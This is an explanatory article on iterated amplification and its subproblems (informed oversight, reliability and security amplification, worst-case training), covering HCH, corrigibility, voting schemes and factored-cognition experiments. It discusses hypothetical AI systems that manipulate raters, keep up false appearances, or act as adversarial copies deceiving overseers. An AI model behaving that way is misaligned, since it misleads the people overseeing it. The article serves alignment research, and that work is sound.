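# Iterated amplification and its subproblems: informed oversight, reliability, security and worst-case training

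## Iterated amplification and the argument that alignment survives each round

Iterated amplification is a proposed way to train artificial intelligence on tasks that people can neither perform nor judge by themselves. Paul Christiano, who did part of the work at the AI company OpenAI, described it in essays and papers between 2016 and 2019. In each round of training, a person works with many copies of the current AI system, and the next system learns from the team's answers. The hope is that the system will become far more capable than any person and stay aligned, which in Christiano's usage means that it is trying to do what its operators want, even if it sometimes makes mistakes. Christiano argued informally that alignment passes from each round to the next, and he turned the gaps in this argument into subproblems: informed oversight, reliability amplification, security amplification and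 training for acceptable behaviour in the worst case.

### Tasks that nobody can judge

A machine-learning system learns from a training signal, such as a label, a demonstration or a reward. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label photographs or judge whether a simulated car drives well. Neither source is good enough for setting economic policy or designing a transit system, because one person cannot do the task or take in enough information to evaluate someone else's attempt.

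Suppose a planner has to review a proposal for rebuilding a city's tram network. An AI trained on her verdicts will judge about as well as she does, errors included. It could learn from real outcomes instead, but each one would take about ten years to observe. The remaining option is to train it on a proxy such as passenger satisfaction, which is easy to measure and roughly tracks what the city wants. Christiano and colleagues warn that a system which maximises reported satisfaction may keep up false appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings.

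Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, describes the same difficulty as a trade-off. Training that sticks closely to human judgment lowers the risk of misalignment but limits ability to near the human level. Training on long-run results removes that limit, but the system then optimises a proxy, and even an almost correct proxy could have a disastrous optimum. Christiano proposes keeping the training close to the overseer's judgment and making the overseer more capable.

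### One round

Suppose the planner has an AI assistant from the previous round and can run as many copies of it as she likes. She asks one copy to compare the usefulness of the new and old networks, another to compare their total costs, and a third to look for risks. Each question splits into smaller ones. Usefulness depends on which neighbourhoods the lines serve and on likely ridership, and a ridership forecast starts from current usage, corrected for measurement errors. She then weighs the answers, which takes facts and also value judgments, such as how much disruption during construction is tolerable or how to trade costs now against costs in thirty years.

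This is amplification. The planner and her copies together form the overseer, which is slower and more expensive than one copy and, if all goes well, wiser. Distillation follows: a single fast agent learns to give directly the verdict that the whole team would have reached. In the next round the planner works with copies of this new agent. With H for the human and A[n] for the agent after round n, the loop is

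A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n])).

H stays the same person throughout, and only her assistants improve. In the first round the agent may be random, in which case she ignores it and does the work alone. Her way of dividing the problem can be clumsy because, as Christiano and colleagues point out, a team that does 10% better than a single copy of the agent already gives the next agent something to learn from. The new agent doesn't have to divide the problem as she did, and may learn to handle the proposal as a whole.

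Cotra compares the loop with AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program. In AlphaGo Zero, a neural network suggests moves, a slow search through possible continuations improves on the suggestions, and the network learns to predict what the search will choose. Go has rules that determine the winner, but there is no equivalent test for whether a tram network is good, so the goal has to come from how the person asks questions and combines answers.

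Distillation comes in two versions. In the first, which *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls imitative amplification, the new agent learns to imitate the amplified system. In the second, the overseer scores what the agent does, and the agent learns to score well. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, says it is a common misconception that the scheme relies on imitation alone. According to the FAQ, imitation gets a new agent started, but most of the assurance comes from rewarding actions the overseer approves of and from truthful answers about the reasoning behind them. One reader of Cotra's summary thought the imitation version was safe and the reward version unsafe, and asked for separate names. The distinction matters because an agent that searches for high scores can find things its overseer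 did not know.

### The ideal that the loop approximates

If every distillation were a perfect imitation, the final agent would behave like a very large organisation made up of copies of one person. Christiano named this ideal HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH*, first posted in January 2016, describes a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers questions exactly as he would if he had the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of himself, who consults further copies, and so on. Christiano considered HCH the best way he had to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, but added that it had plenty of problems.

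The organisation grows quickly. If each person can consult two copies of the level below, n rounds correspond to 2ⁿ − 1 people. With ten consultations each and ten levels, the tree has about 1.1 billion people. A commenter asked Christiano what such a tree could do if each person had one day. He guessed that it might get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass along references to other copies. He added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus.

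The definition is also ambiguous, because more than one pattern of behaviour satisfies it if the chain of questions never reaches one that Hugh can answer alone. The same commenter imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that such a bad solution might exist and that someone would have to rule it out. Any version that could be built is weaker still, because a machine that predicts what a person would say after consulting that same machine can be no more capable than its underlying predictor. The system also becomes less capable as the person becomes more guarded.

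### The induction

The argument that the loop preserves alignment has the form of a proof by induction, though Christiano never claimed to have a proof.

- Base case: the person wants what she wants, and the first agent, which learns from her alone, is aligned with her.
- Amplification step: if A[n] is aligned, then the person working with many copies of A[n] is aligned too.
- Distillation step: if that overseer is aligned, then the agent A[n+1] that trains against it is aligned.

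If all three hold, every agent in the series is aligned, however many rounds there are. A parallel argument must show that each amplification adds more ability than the following distillation loses. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes this as two steps forward and one step back. The new agent is stronger than the last one but much weaker than the team that judges it, so the team should be able to detect any plan the agent might make against it.

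Christiano wrote in March 2017 that nobody had formalised these claims and that a complete formalisation might be impossible. He added that small chances of failure can grow exponentially through the induction. Suppose an agent gives a ruinous answer once in a million times, independently each time, and that one such answer spoils the planner's verdict. If she makes a thousand calls to the agent, about one verdict in a thousand is spoiled. If the next agent fails at that higher rate and she again makes a thousand calls, her verdict is spoiled about 63% of the time. He nonetheless put the chance that the basic strategy could eventually work for model-free reinforcement learning (trial-and-error learning without an explicit model of the world) at "perhaps as high as 50%".

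Alignment is also a vague property to preserve through a hundred rounds. Each delegation could distort the person's wishes a little, and the distortions could add up. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano proposed preserving corrigibility instead. An agent is corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right AI and fix it if they did not, keeps them informed about its behaviour, and leaves them in effective control. The planner's assistant may be slightly wrong about how much she cares about noise. If it is corrigible, it can still predict that she would want the error corrected, so it asks her. Such errors should shrink over time, so a system only has to start out roughly right. Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction. He conceded that his earlier arguments should have tried to preserve corrigibility rather than alignment in the fuller sense.

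The concession makes the induction more plausible, but it also makes the argument depend much more on corrigibility. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had introduced the concept to the field, worried that a system might look corrigible while it was less intelligent than people and then develop extreme behaviour when it became more intelligent. Christiano replied that he expected corrigibility to shape how an agent reasons, without the agent ever consulting it as an explicit principle. He called his account "not at all formal", and he granted that corrigibility which an agent has to learn gives no protection if the learning itself is unreliable. Within the team, each copy answers to whoever asked it the question, and Christiano said elsewhere that this leads back to the end user only if the overseer has the right motives. According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, he would be far more pessimistic about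 the whole agenda if corrigibility proved fragile or hard to learn safely.

### Where each subproblem enters

Three of the difficulties concern the amplification step, where a group of copies may not be well-meaning even if each copy is. The planner must first be able to break her question into parts. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) assumes that a person can identify smaller components of a task and can do very small instances of it directly. The accompanying experiments used toy problems and replaced the person with a hand-written program. A bad division also threatens alignment. If one copy proposes "raise the number of trips" as a subgoal and another pursues it without knowing why, the second may count every change of tram as a new trip. The team would then be optimising something the planner did not want.

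Reliability amplification addresses the risk of an occasional ruinous answer among the thousand calls. It combines copies so that the group fails less often than its members do. That does not help if one input makes all the copies fail together. For example, a paragraph in the tram proposal might be so oddly persuasive that every copy recommends approval, and any additional copies would do the same. Security amplification is meant to produce a group for which such inputs are harder to find.

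The distillation step can go wrong even if the overseer is sound. During training, the new agent may notice that the ridership figures come from a year with a bus strike. If the planner's team misses this, it may reward a verdict that the agent has reason to think wrong. Informed oversight is the problem of ensuring that the overseer knows everything the agent knows about how good an action is. Training for acceptable behaviour in the worst case is also needed because, even if the team scores every training example correctly, the agent may still do something terrible on a rare proposal unlike any of them.

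Researchers often call the two sides of this divide outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means that the training signal rewards the right behaviour, and inner alignment means that the trained system pursues what the signal rewards. Informed oversight is mainly an outer alignment problem, and worst-case training is mainly an inner one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, doubted Christiano's answers to both. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* records that he was optimistic about verification, interpretability and adversarial training as routes to inner alignment, while MIRI was pessimistic. MIRI also thought his outer alignment proposals merely obscured the core difficulty, but he was not yet convinced that there was a deep difficulty.

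In a critique published by MIRI, Yudkowsky objected to the scheme as a whole. He could not find any concrete version in which all the parts worked at once, because Christiano's replies to one difficulty seemed to him to make others worse. To meet this objection, a solution to one subproblem must still work when the requirements of the other steps are also met, and some of the subproblems depend on one another.

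### Three research areas and three requirements

In February 2017 Christiano grouped the open work into three areas. Reliability and robustness dealt with models that perform well on average in training but may behave arbitrarily badly outside it, or on a small part of the training data. He thought the field understood this problem well but that it looked very hard. Reward learning dealt with finding objectives close enough to what people want, and he thought the known approaches were much closer to working. Deliberation and amplification dealt with going beyond human performance, and he described that area as almost empty.

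The areas correspond to steps in the loop. Reward learning and robustness make up distillation, which turns a slow, trustworthy overseer into a fast, trustworthy agent. Amplification then turns the fast agent back into a slow but stronger overseer. The word "reliability" can mislead, because Christiano put reliability amplification in the third area, while "reliability" in the first area's name refers to the behaviour of the trained model.

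He wanted solutions to be secure, competitive and scalable. A secure method works even under adversarial conditions. No AI can perform well on every input, but he thought it reasonable to hope for one that never responds to a bad input by actively trying to hurt people. He wanted arguments that a method was secure, as well as favourable test results, because software that works in ordinary use often breaks when somebody attacks it.

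A competitive method adds little to the cost of unsafe training. In one of Christiano's examples, the overseer costs a thousand times as much to run as the agent, but training consults it only once for every ten thousand runs of the agent. That adds 10%, and other safety measures add another 10%, for a total overhead of 20%, which he said he would be happy with. If the overhead is much larger, the people who accept the most risk will build the most efficient systems, and stopping them would take international coordination. He also thought it was easy to tell whether a method was plausibly competitive but very hard to tell how far short an uncompetitive one would fall, which leaves room for wishful thinking.

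A method is scalable if it keeps working as the underlying learning becomes more powerful. A fixed reward function that is slightly wrong is not scalable, because a sufficiently sophisticated agent will exploit the error.

Much of the subproblems' difficulty comes from these demands. If competitiveness were not required, the planner could reject every recommendation her team did not fully understand, and informed oversight would hardly be a problem. If security were not required, she could tolerate a persuasive paragraph that nobody was likely to write.

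A commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, doubted that the requirements were either achievable or necessary. The commenter thought researchers might search for years for a provably robust method without finding one or learning why they couldn't, while the systems people actually built turned out robust enough to avoid catastrophe. Christiano had partly anticipated this objection in his essay. He wrote that if the requirements are impossible to meet, a clear understanding of why would be a key result, since it could guide less ambitious research and help people prepare for a future without a fully satisfying solution. His reply depends on someone being able to find the reason. The commenter was pessimistic about that, but less confidently so because conceptual work had been very important in a few past cases.

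## Answering hard questions in small pieces

Every version of amplification assumes that many workers can answer a hard question together when each does only a small part. The non-profit Ought (2018), which tested the idea on people, called it factored cognition. OpenAI gave the example of defending a computer network. A person splits the job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and ways the two might interact, and the splitting continues until someone only has to decide whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

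The assumption is about what the group can do, not whether it is aligned. The team that counts every change of tram as a new trip may be very good at raising the count, while a team of honest and careful people may fail to plan a tram network because they can't find a way to divide the work. The induction needs both capability and alignment, but most of the experiments measured only capability, though Ought's also included people who argued for false answers.

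### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop on five puzzles with known solutions. In one, the task is to find where an item ends up after up to 63 applications of a permutation, a rule that rearranges 64 items. The other four tasks are to find the distance between two points in a network, the value of a variable defined through a chain of other variables, the label of the tree that contains a given point, and the sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern.

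In place of a person, the experiment used a program, H, that knows how to split each question. For the permutation σ it uses two identities:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)) and σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x))).

To apply the rule five times, H asks the agent X where two applications take x. If X answers y, H asks where two applications take y, then looks up where a single application takes that second answer. Questions about single applications are "primitive questions", to which H always receives the correct reply. If H kept splitting the problem until only single applications remained, 63 applications would take 63 look-ups, whereas the trained agent has to give the result directly.

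Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers sampled questions with the help of X, and the system records every subquestion and every final answer.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict what H would ask and conclude.
3. H′ takes over H's role and, again with the help of X, answers many more questions.
4. X learns to predict those answers from the questions alone.

H′ does most of the work the expert would otherwise have to do. As X improves, H′ receives subanswers unlike those it was trained on, so its training has to continue throughout. The puzzles start at size 8 and grow towards 64, one step each time X predicts at least 85% of the answers in its training data.

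Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, in which the model sees the correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown and used about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct examples, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H, depending on the task. X still trained on a large number of answers, so the saving is in the expert's time, which would be the scarce resource in a realistic setting.

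Accuracy fell slightly with each extra level of splitting. The amplified system needed several of X's answers from the level below to be right at once, so it did a little worse than X did on that level. The loss did no harm on puzzles this clean.

The experiments did not test the central assumption. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the results do not show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks, because the researchers knew a correct split for every puzzle in advance. The puzzles contained no natural language. The researchers also chose a range of training questions that already covered every subquestion, whereas a designer would otherwise have to arrange that coverage. As for alignment, nobody in the set-up tried to mislead anyone, and X had no aim that could differ from H's. H guarded against incompetence by returning a question mark when the subanswers were inconsistent.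 The experiments did show that a model can learn a task from the way an expert splits and recombines questions, without any outside measure of success.

The paper's case for real tasks rests on an analogy with human organisations, which often outperform individuals. Copies of an agent should be easier to manage than employees, because they have no careers or office politics, and they can work one after another on a task that can't be done in parallel.

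### Ought's experiments with people

Late in 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions on Mosaic, its web app for splitting questions into trees of subquestions. Each session had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. They worked mostly on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test, and usually had 90 seconds for each piece. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought was confident that the same people could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time. Overall, factored cognition seemed to Ought "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", though it thought the sessions had probably not reached the problem's core difficulty.

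A second project, Relay, did not use the tree. Participants took ten-minute turns on a mathematical programming puzzle and left notes for the next person. Ninety-eight people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles, of which they solved four. This is little evidence about splitting itself. Ought pointed out that some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone, and that strangers passed on programming errors that their successors did not expect.

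In March 2019, Ought switched from splitting up the work of answering questions to splitting up the evaluation of answers that somebody else had produced. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that splitting up any interesting task had required extremely large trees of subtasks. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku, and a judgment of which of two answers is better can also serve as a reward for an agent that cannot copy its teacher exactly.

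In the new experiments, a judge had to answer a question such as what a music critic thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review, one honest and one trying to trick the judge, proposed different answers. The judge could ask them up to six questions. Each question went to a different judge, who had to choose between the experts' rival replies in the same way. The experts could not misquote the review, so the judges could rely on the quotations.

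Ought could not show that the method worked reliably with an adversary in the game. Participants did not develop good strategies for asking questions, and they made avoidable mistakes that could let the malicious expert win, so Ought began exploring voting among several judges. The trees also stayed large. One ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and never reached a verdict. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the rest.

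The last experiment (Ought, January 2020) was simpler. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert argued for the claim whether it was likely true or likely false, using subclaims supported by short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if every step passed. Ought analysed 49 arguments and collected 2,722 judgments.

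Judges who saw only the claim performed at chance. When they saw quotations that directly supported or undermined it, the method classified 65% of the claims correctly, and with a layer of subclaims between the claim and the quotations, it classified 69% correctly. With subclaims, 10 of the 11 claims that passed were true, but 14 of the 24 true claims failed. These figures are optimistic because Ought chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data. Under another rule, the accuracy with subclaims was 59%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step.

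The small gap between 65% and 69% matters more for amplification than either number, because the scheme depends on extra levels helping. Ought wrote that its results did not show a significant difference between one level and two. Some judges in the two-level version had also read more text.

The errors show why short pieces can mislead. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", by which Ebert meant immature people in their twenties. Clues to their age were scattered through the review, and no 200-character quotation could correct the first impression. Nine false claims passed under one of the rules, and in eight of them the judges had not noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing. Researchers studying debate between AI systems later encountered a harder version of the problem,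 the obfuscated argument, in which nobody can locate the faulty step.

Ought concluded that its method could tell some valid arguments from invalid ones but was brittle even for arguments of a few steps. It also listed the study's flaws, including that Ought's own employees had written the claims and picked ones that suited the format. Evans (2020) shared the results with alignment researchers in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on Christiano's essays, remarked there that the experiments did not seem very conclusive and that the promised follow-ups had not appeared. By then, Ought had moved on to Elicit, which began as a tool for forecasters.

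### Summaries of whole books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), machines did most of the small tasks. It was an OpenAI project, and Christiano was one of its two managers. A fixed procedure cut each book into about 200 passages. A version of the language model GPT-3 summarised each passage, then summarised groups of ten to thirteen summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. The model also saw earlier summaries from the same level so that it could follow the story.

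People trained the model by writing sample summaries and by choosing the better of two. They compared each summary only with the text the model was given, so nobody had to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimated that each data point would otherwise have cost more than 50 times as much. But a person could approve a faithful summary of earlier summaries that were already wrong.

For the test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from one to seven. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a six and over 15% received a five. Human summaries sometimes received these scores too. On average, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events.

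Whole-book summaries scored lower than any of the separate steps because errors from every level accumulated in them. Training at the upper levels did not help. A model trained only on the opening branch of the tree did about as well as one trained on the full tree, and the last model trained on the full tree was worse than the one before it.

Some mistakes came from splitting the text. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance. The model had not read the rest of the chapter and summarized this as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also describe a harder case, in which hints of love or resentment build up over a whole book but each is too minor to include in a chapter summary. Later steps cannot recover the theme because the earlier summaries all leave it out.

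The project applied the idea to natural language and real human judgment, where earlier work had used toy puzzles. It did not test whether a person or a model can find a good way to split a task, because the procedure for dividing books was fixed. It also did not distil the whole tree into one model that could summarise a book directly. Wu and colleagues left open which kinds of task can be split.

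### Language models that call themselves

By 2025 language models could do the splitting themselves. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) put a long text into a programming environment and told the model little more than its length. The model then wrote code to look at parts of the text, cut it up, call language models on the pieces, often in a loop, and combine the results. They designed the method to handle long inputs, not to address alignment.

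One of their tests has questions about pairs of entries in a list, so the work grows with the square of the list's length. GPT-5, one of the strongest models of 2025, scored close to zero when it read the list in the ordinary way, even though the list easily fit in its memory. Another test has questions about collections of code, some too long for the model to read at once. The table gives the scores for GPT-5, which delegated to the smaller GPT-5-mini, and for the open model Qwen3-Coder. At depth 0 the model can write code but cannot call other models. At depth 1 it can call them, and at greater depths those models can call models too.

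| Set-up in Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5, pairs | GPT-5, code | Qwen3-Coder, pairs | Qwen3-Coder, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.1 | 24.0 | 0.1 | 20.0 |
| Depth 0 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 17.3 | 66.0 |
| Depth 1 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 23.1 | 56.0 |
| Depth 2 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 19.0 | 54.0 |
| Depth 3 | 76.0 | 58.0 | 21.1 | 44.0 |

Each further level helped GPT-5 on the pairs task, which is the pattern Ought had hoped to find. But much of the gain on both tasks comes from writing code, before any delegation. Qwen3-Coder did worse on code questions the more it could delegate. Zhang and colleagues attribute its trouble with depth to frequent programming errors, which spread to the calls below. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction using two other open models, found that deeper recursion led to redundant calls, badly formatted output and much higher costs.

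Dividing a problem well is a separate skill from solving it. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone and 50.6% with one level of delegation, but its mathematics score fell from 26% to 5.6%. When the researchers added hints on how to divide the problems, the overall score rose to 65.6% and the mathematics score to 32%.

Other work divides the labour more strictly. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines a model that can open a separate context for a subproblem and return only the answer to the context that opened it. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies how such models learn, and there too the running copy reads only its own part of the work. Copies in HCH consult each other in a similar way. Since the copy that asked cannot see how the other copy reached its answer, it has to accept the answer without checking the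 reasoning or ask again.

These results support the capability half of the assumption. Several calls to a model, each on a small piece of a task, can do better than a single call on the whole task, and a model can fill the coordinating role that Christiano gave to a person. The support is strongest for tasks that are hard because they involve a lot of material. It is also limited to tests with known answers, in which no copy of the model was trying to deceive the others.

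The results also do not amount to iterated amplification, because they lack the distillation step. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 records of a larger model at work, and its scores rose by a median of 28%. But the small model learned how to split tasks and delegate them, so it corresponds to H′ in the 2018 experiment, not to X.

### Skills that cannot be taken apart

Wei Dai had raised a more basic objection, using translation as an example. A person who has read many English phrases alongside their French versions acquires a feel for what sounds right. She can use this skill only by translating and cannot write down its parts for colleagues, so a group whose members each see only a few words cannot use it.

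Christiano accepted the example but proposed to keep splitting. In his procedure, meta-execution, no single copy of the agent sees the whole input, so none would read the complete sentence, and the translation would get worse. After enough rounds, the agent might know no French and could only suggest consulting a dictionary. Christiano called the result an impoverished overseer, a person who could answer only perhaps the billion most common simple questions.

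He thought this loss might be acceptable if the impoverished overseer remained general enough that sufficiently many copies could still become arbitrarily capable. The copies would lack particular knowledge, but they could learn to consult outside sources, including human experts, and a later agent could absorb what they found. Using outside sources also carries risks, which they would have to weigh against the benefits.

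The reply depends on whether all other reasoning can be built from a small set of simple questions. If people can reason about anything at all, a set of some size is enough, since it could contain every question a person can put into words in a lifetime. Finding a small one is much harder, and Christiano said it seemed to require a better understanding of intelligence. If amplification did work well, he thought there was about a 50% chance that it would use an explicit core of reasoning that people understood, and about a 50% chance that it would use a messy one learned from them.

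Even a general group could fail to meet his demand that the method be competitive. A rival who trains on whole sentences never loses the feel for French, which the group has to rebuild from dictionaries and advice. Distillation doesn't automatically restore it, because the agent learns only from the group's poor translations.

Ought moved from producing answers to checking them, which suggests another way to keep such skills. A fluent agent could translate the whole sentence, and the group would split up only the work of judging the translation. But a group that knows French only from a dictionary may miss a nuance the agent caught, and reward the worse translation.

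## Making rare failures rarer: reliability amplification

As the example of the planner's thousand calls showed, rare failures become common over repeated rounds. This happens even with small teams. If the planner consults only ten copies, each copy fails 1% of the time, and a single failure ruins her verdict, then the team fails about 10% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and further rounds push the rate towards 100%. A lower starting rate only delays this. With ten copies per round, an agent that fails once in a billion times will fail 63% of the time after nine rounds.

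Christiano described reliability amplification as a remedy in October 2016. He proposed pairing it with capability amplification, his term for the step that makes a team more capable than its members. A single procedure that added capability without losing reliability would also work, but he thought it would be strictly harder to design. He wrote that if reliability amplification did not work well, cascading failures could be fatal to attempts to build a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones.

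### A small chance of an adversary

Christiano models failure in terms of policies, which are rules for how an agent responds to whatever it observes. A benign policy is, roughly, one that never works against the people it serves. An agent is ε-close to benign if its distribution over policies is within total variation distance ε of some benign distribution, meaning that the probabilities the two give to any event differ by at most ε. More simply, we can picture each copy of the agent being randomly assigned a policy before it starts work, a benign one with probability 1 − ε and an adversarial one with probability ε.

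The model pessimistically assumes that a failing copy stays competent and may choose the most damaging answer available. Its optimistic assumption is that the coin toss deciding whether a copy fails doesn't depend on the question. A policy only counts as benign if it is benign on every input, so no question can make all the copies fail together. One reader objected that the method needed independent results and that combining three identical agents would be useless. Christiano agreed, and pointed to this part of the definition.

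The problem is then to organize copies of an agent that is ε-close to benign into a group that is δ-close to a benign policy of similar capability, where δ is much smaller than ε. The group must act within some time limit, such as a day.

### Three copies and a vote

Christiano's scheme uses three copies to make each decision. They talk for a while, and each proposes an action. They then hold an approval vote, in which each copy may approve any number of the three proposals, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals.

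If all three copies are benign, the result is benign. If two or three are adversarial, they win the vote, but the chance of that is only about 3ε² if failures are independent. The scheme's benefit therefore depends on the case of one adversary and two benign copies, which has a probability of about 3ε. Picking a proposal at random would let the adversary win a third of the time, giving a total failure rate of ε, the same as using one copy. If the adversary wins only one time in ten, the failure rate falls to about 0.3ε. If the benign copies always recognise and approve each other's proposals, it falls to about 3ε². Christiano hoped that benign copies could do at least somewhat better than chance at recognising each other or good actions, because repeating the procedure could turn even a modest advantage into a large reduction in failures.

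Sequences of decisions are harder. Suppose three copies are planning a tram network in stages, and one proposes starting with a depot in the north because it plans to add a ring line later. If the depot wins the vote, the other two copies don't know what it was for. The group now depends on the copy that proposed it, and if that copy is adversarial, the others can't continue the plan without it. Voting again at every stage doesn't help, because the plan is in one copy's private state (the notes and intentions behind its visible actions). Christiano concluded that the copies must be able to write together a consensus version of this state that any of them could continue from. He thought it would also be enough for pairs of copies to do this, as long as the third could arbitrate if one of the pair failed later.

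Engineers can easily make unreliable computers reliable by running each calculation three times and taking the majority answer. This triples the computation and cuts the error rate from ε to the order of ε². Christiano listed three reasons why reliability amplification is more subtle.

One difficulty is that a calculation has a single correct result, while there may be many good tram plans. He imagined an agent that picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies with good answers cannot agree on one of them, the bad answer is as likely to be chosen as any other, and the failure rate stays at 1%.

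The copies also need roughly balanced abilities. With three copies, the chance that at least one is adversarial is about 3ε, compared with ε for a single copy. Even an adversary that cannot get its own proposal adopted can tip the vote between the other two proposals. The other copies can compensate by favouring the better proposal if the adversary is no cleverer than they are, but a much cleverer adversary can favour a proposal whose flaw they cannot see.

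Finally, the copies have less time to think, because each one also has to argue for its proposal and criticise the others. Machines in ordinary redundant computing don't have this extra work. Christiano was not sure that anything could make up for the lost time.

### When a round gains

Voting makes the group more reliable but less capable, and splitting up questions has the opposite effect. The scheme needs to combine the two in a way that improves both reliability and capability.

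Combining voting with capability amplification is almost guaranteed to make an agent both more capable and more reliable if voting reduces the failure rate from ε to the order of ε². Suppose the agent needs N rounds of capability amplification to regain the ability it loses in one vote, and each round multiplies the failure rate by ten. The rate after the vote and the N rounds is about 3ε² × 10ᴺ, which is smaller than ε whenever ε is below 1/(3 × 10ᴺ). If N is three, any agent that fails less than once in 3,000 times can improve in both respects. N does not depend on ε, so a sufficiently reliable agent always meets this condition.

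Christiano regarded ε² as roughly the best case. He considered it more likely that voting would only divide the failure rate by some constant, and for that case he gave a different condition. It uses four quantities:

- R is the factor by which one step of reliability amplification divides the failure rate.
- Δ is the capability that this step costs.
- R′ is the factor by which one step of capability amplification multiplies the failure rate.
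- Δ′ is the capability that this step adds.

A designer who takes m steps of reliability amplification and n steps of capability amplification gains capability if nΔ′ is greater than mΔ. The failure rate falls if m log R is greater than n log R′, with logarithms because the factors multiply. Both can hold at once, for some choice of m and n, exactly when

Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

In words, the capability gained for each tenfold loss of reliability must exceed the capability lost for each tenfold improvement. Suppose splitting up a question makes failures ten times as common and a vote makes them a third as common. Undoing one split then takes about 2.1 votes, so a split must add more than 2.1 times the capability that a vote loses. The combined procedure must also be efficient enough to use as a training signal. Christiano called the condition quite plausible but far from certain. He also noted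 that the person and the learning method limit reliability, however many votes the copies hold.

He added the vote to ALBA, his prototype code for the overall scheme, where it runs just before the step that builds the tree of consultations. This let him change one entry in his list of open issues from "will fail" to "needs improvement".

### Failures that the copies share

The calculation changes if copies tend to fail together. The following figures are illustrative, not Christiano's. They assume that each copy fails with probability 0.001, that perfect recognition lets the benign copies win whenever they outnumber the adversaries, and that the planner then asks ten questions, any of which can ruin her verdict.

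| | Failure rate for one question | Failure rate for the planner's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No vote | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Vote of three, independent failures | 0.000003 | 0.00003 |
| Vote of three, one tenth of failures shared by all copies | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

If failures are independent, the new team is more than thirty times as reliable as a single copy. If one failure in ten is shared, the team is no more reliable than a single copy, even with three hundred copies voting, because extra copies only remove failures that they don't share. A round that asks ten questions improves reliability only if fewer than one in ten failures is shared. For the thousand calls in the earlier example, fewer than one in a thousand can be shared.

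*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a single-author preprint on combining unreliable problem-solvers, proves general results of the same kind. For a question with two possible answers, if each vote is correct with probability p above one half, the chance of a wrong majority among n independent votes is at most exp(−2n(p − ½)²), which falls exponentially as n grows. If p is below one half, more votes make the majority more likely to be wrong. If a shared cause of error can push the voters' accuracy below one half, no number of votes can eliminate the resulting failures. So p has to exceed one half on each question, not just on average. For example, if each copy has a 60% chance of being wrong on a particular question, the majority of three independent copies is wrong about 65% of the time.

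A commenter on the AI Alignment Forum had raised this objection to Christiano's scheme, writing that voting amplifies failure on any questions where the agent is very likely to fail. The scheme seemed to assume that an agent becomes incorrigible at random, regardless of input, and the commenter could not see how that would happen. If small inputs keep the agent corrigible, there should be no random failures left for the vote to remove. And if training for worst-case behaviour worked perfectly, voting would be unnecessary.

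That last point is correct, but perfect training is hard to achieve. If worst-case training left even one random failure in a million, a few rounds of splitting would make failure common, and voting could prevent that. The objection is stronger when training is imperfect. Training removes the failures that trainers can find, and the rest are likely to be tied to unusual inputs. Copies of the agent would share those failures, so voting would help least against the ones that remain after training.

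The need for a vote also depends on the kind of distillation. Christiano thought that some form of reliability amplification was necessary if the new agent learned by imitation, or by imitation combined with reinforcement learning. Using only reinforcement learning from the overseer's approval already provides some of it. Suppose the overseer scores actions from 0 to 1 and makes random errors 1% of the time. A disastrous action that should score 0 then averages at most 0.01, while a good action that should score 1 averages at least 0.99, so the agent learns to avoid the disastrous one. An agent trained to imitate the overseer would copy its bad answers 1% of the time.

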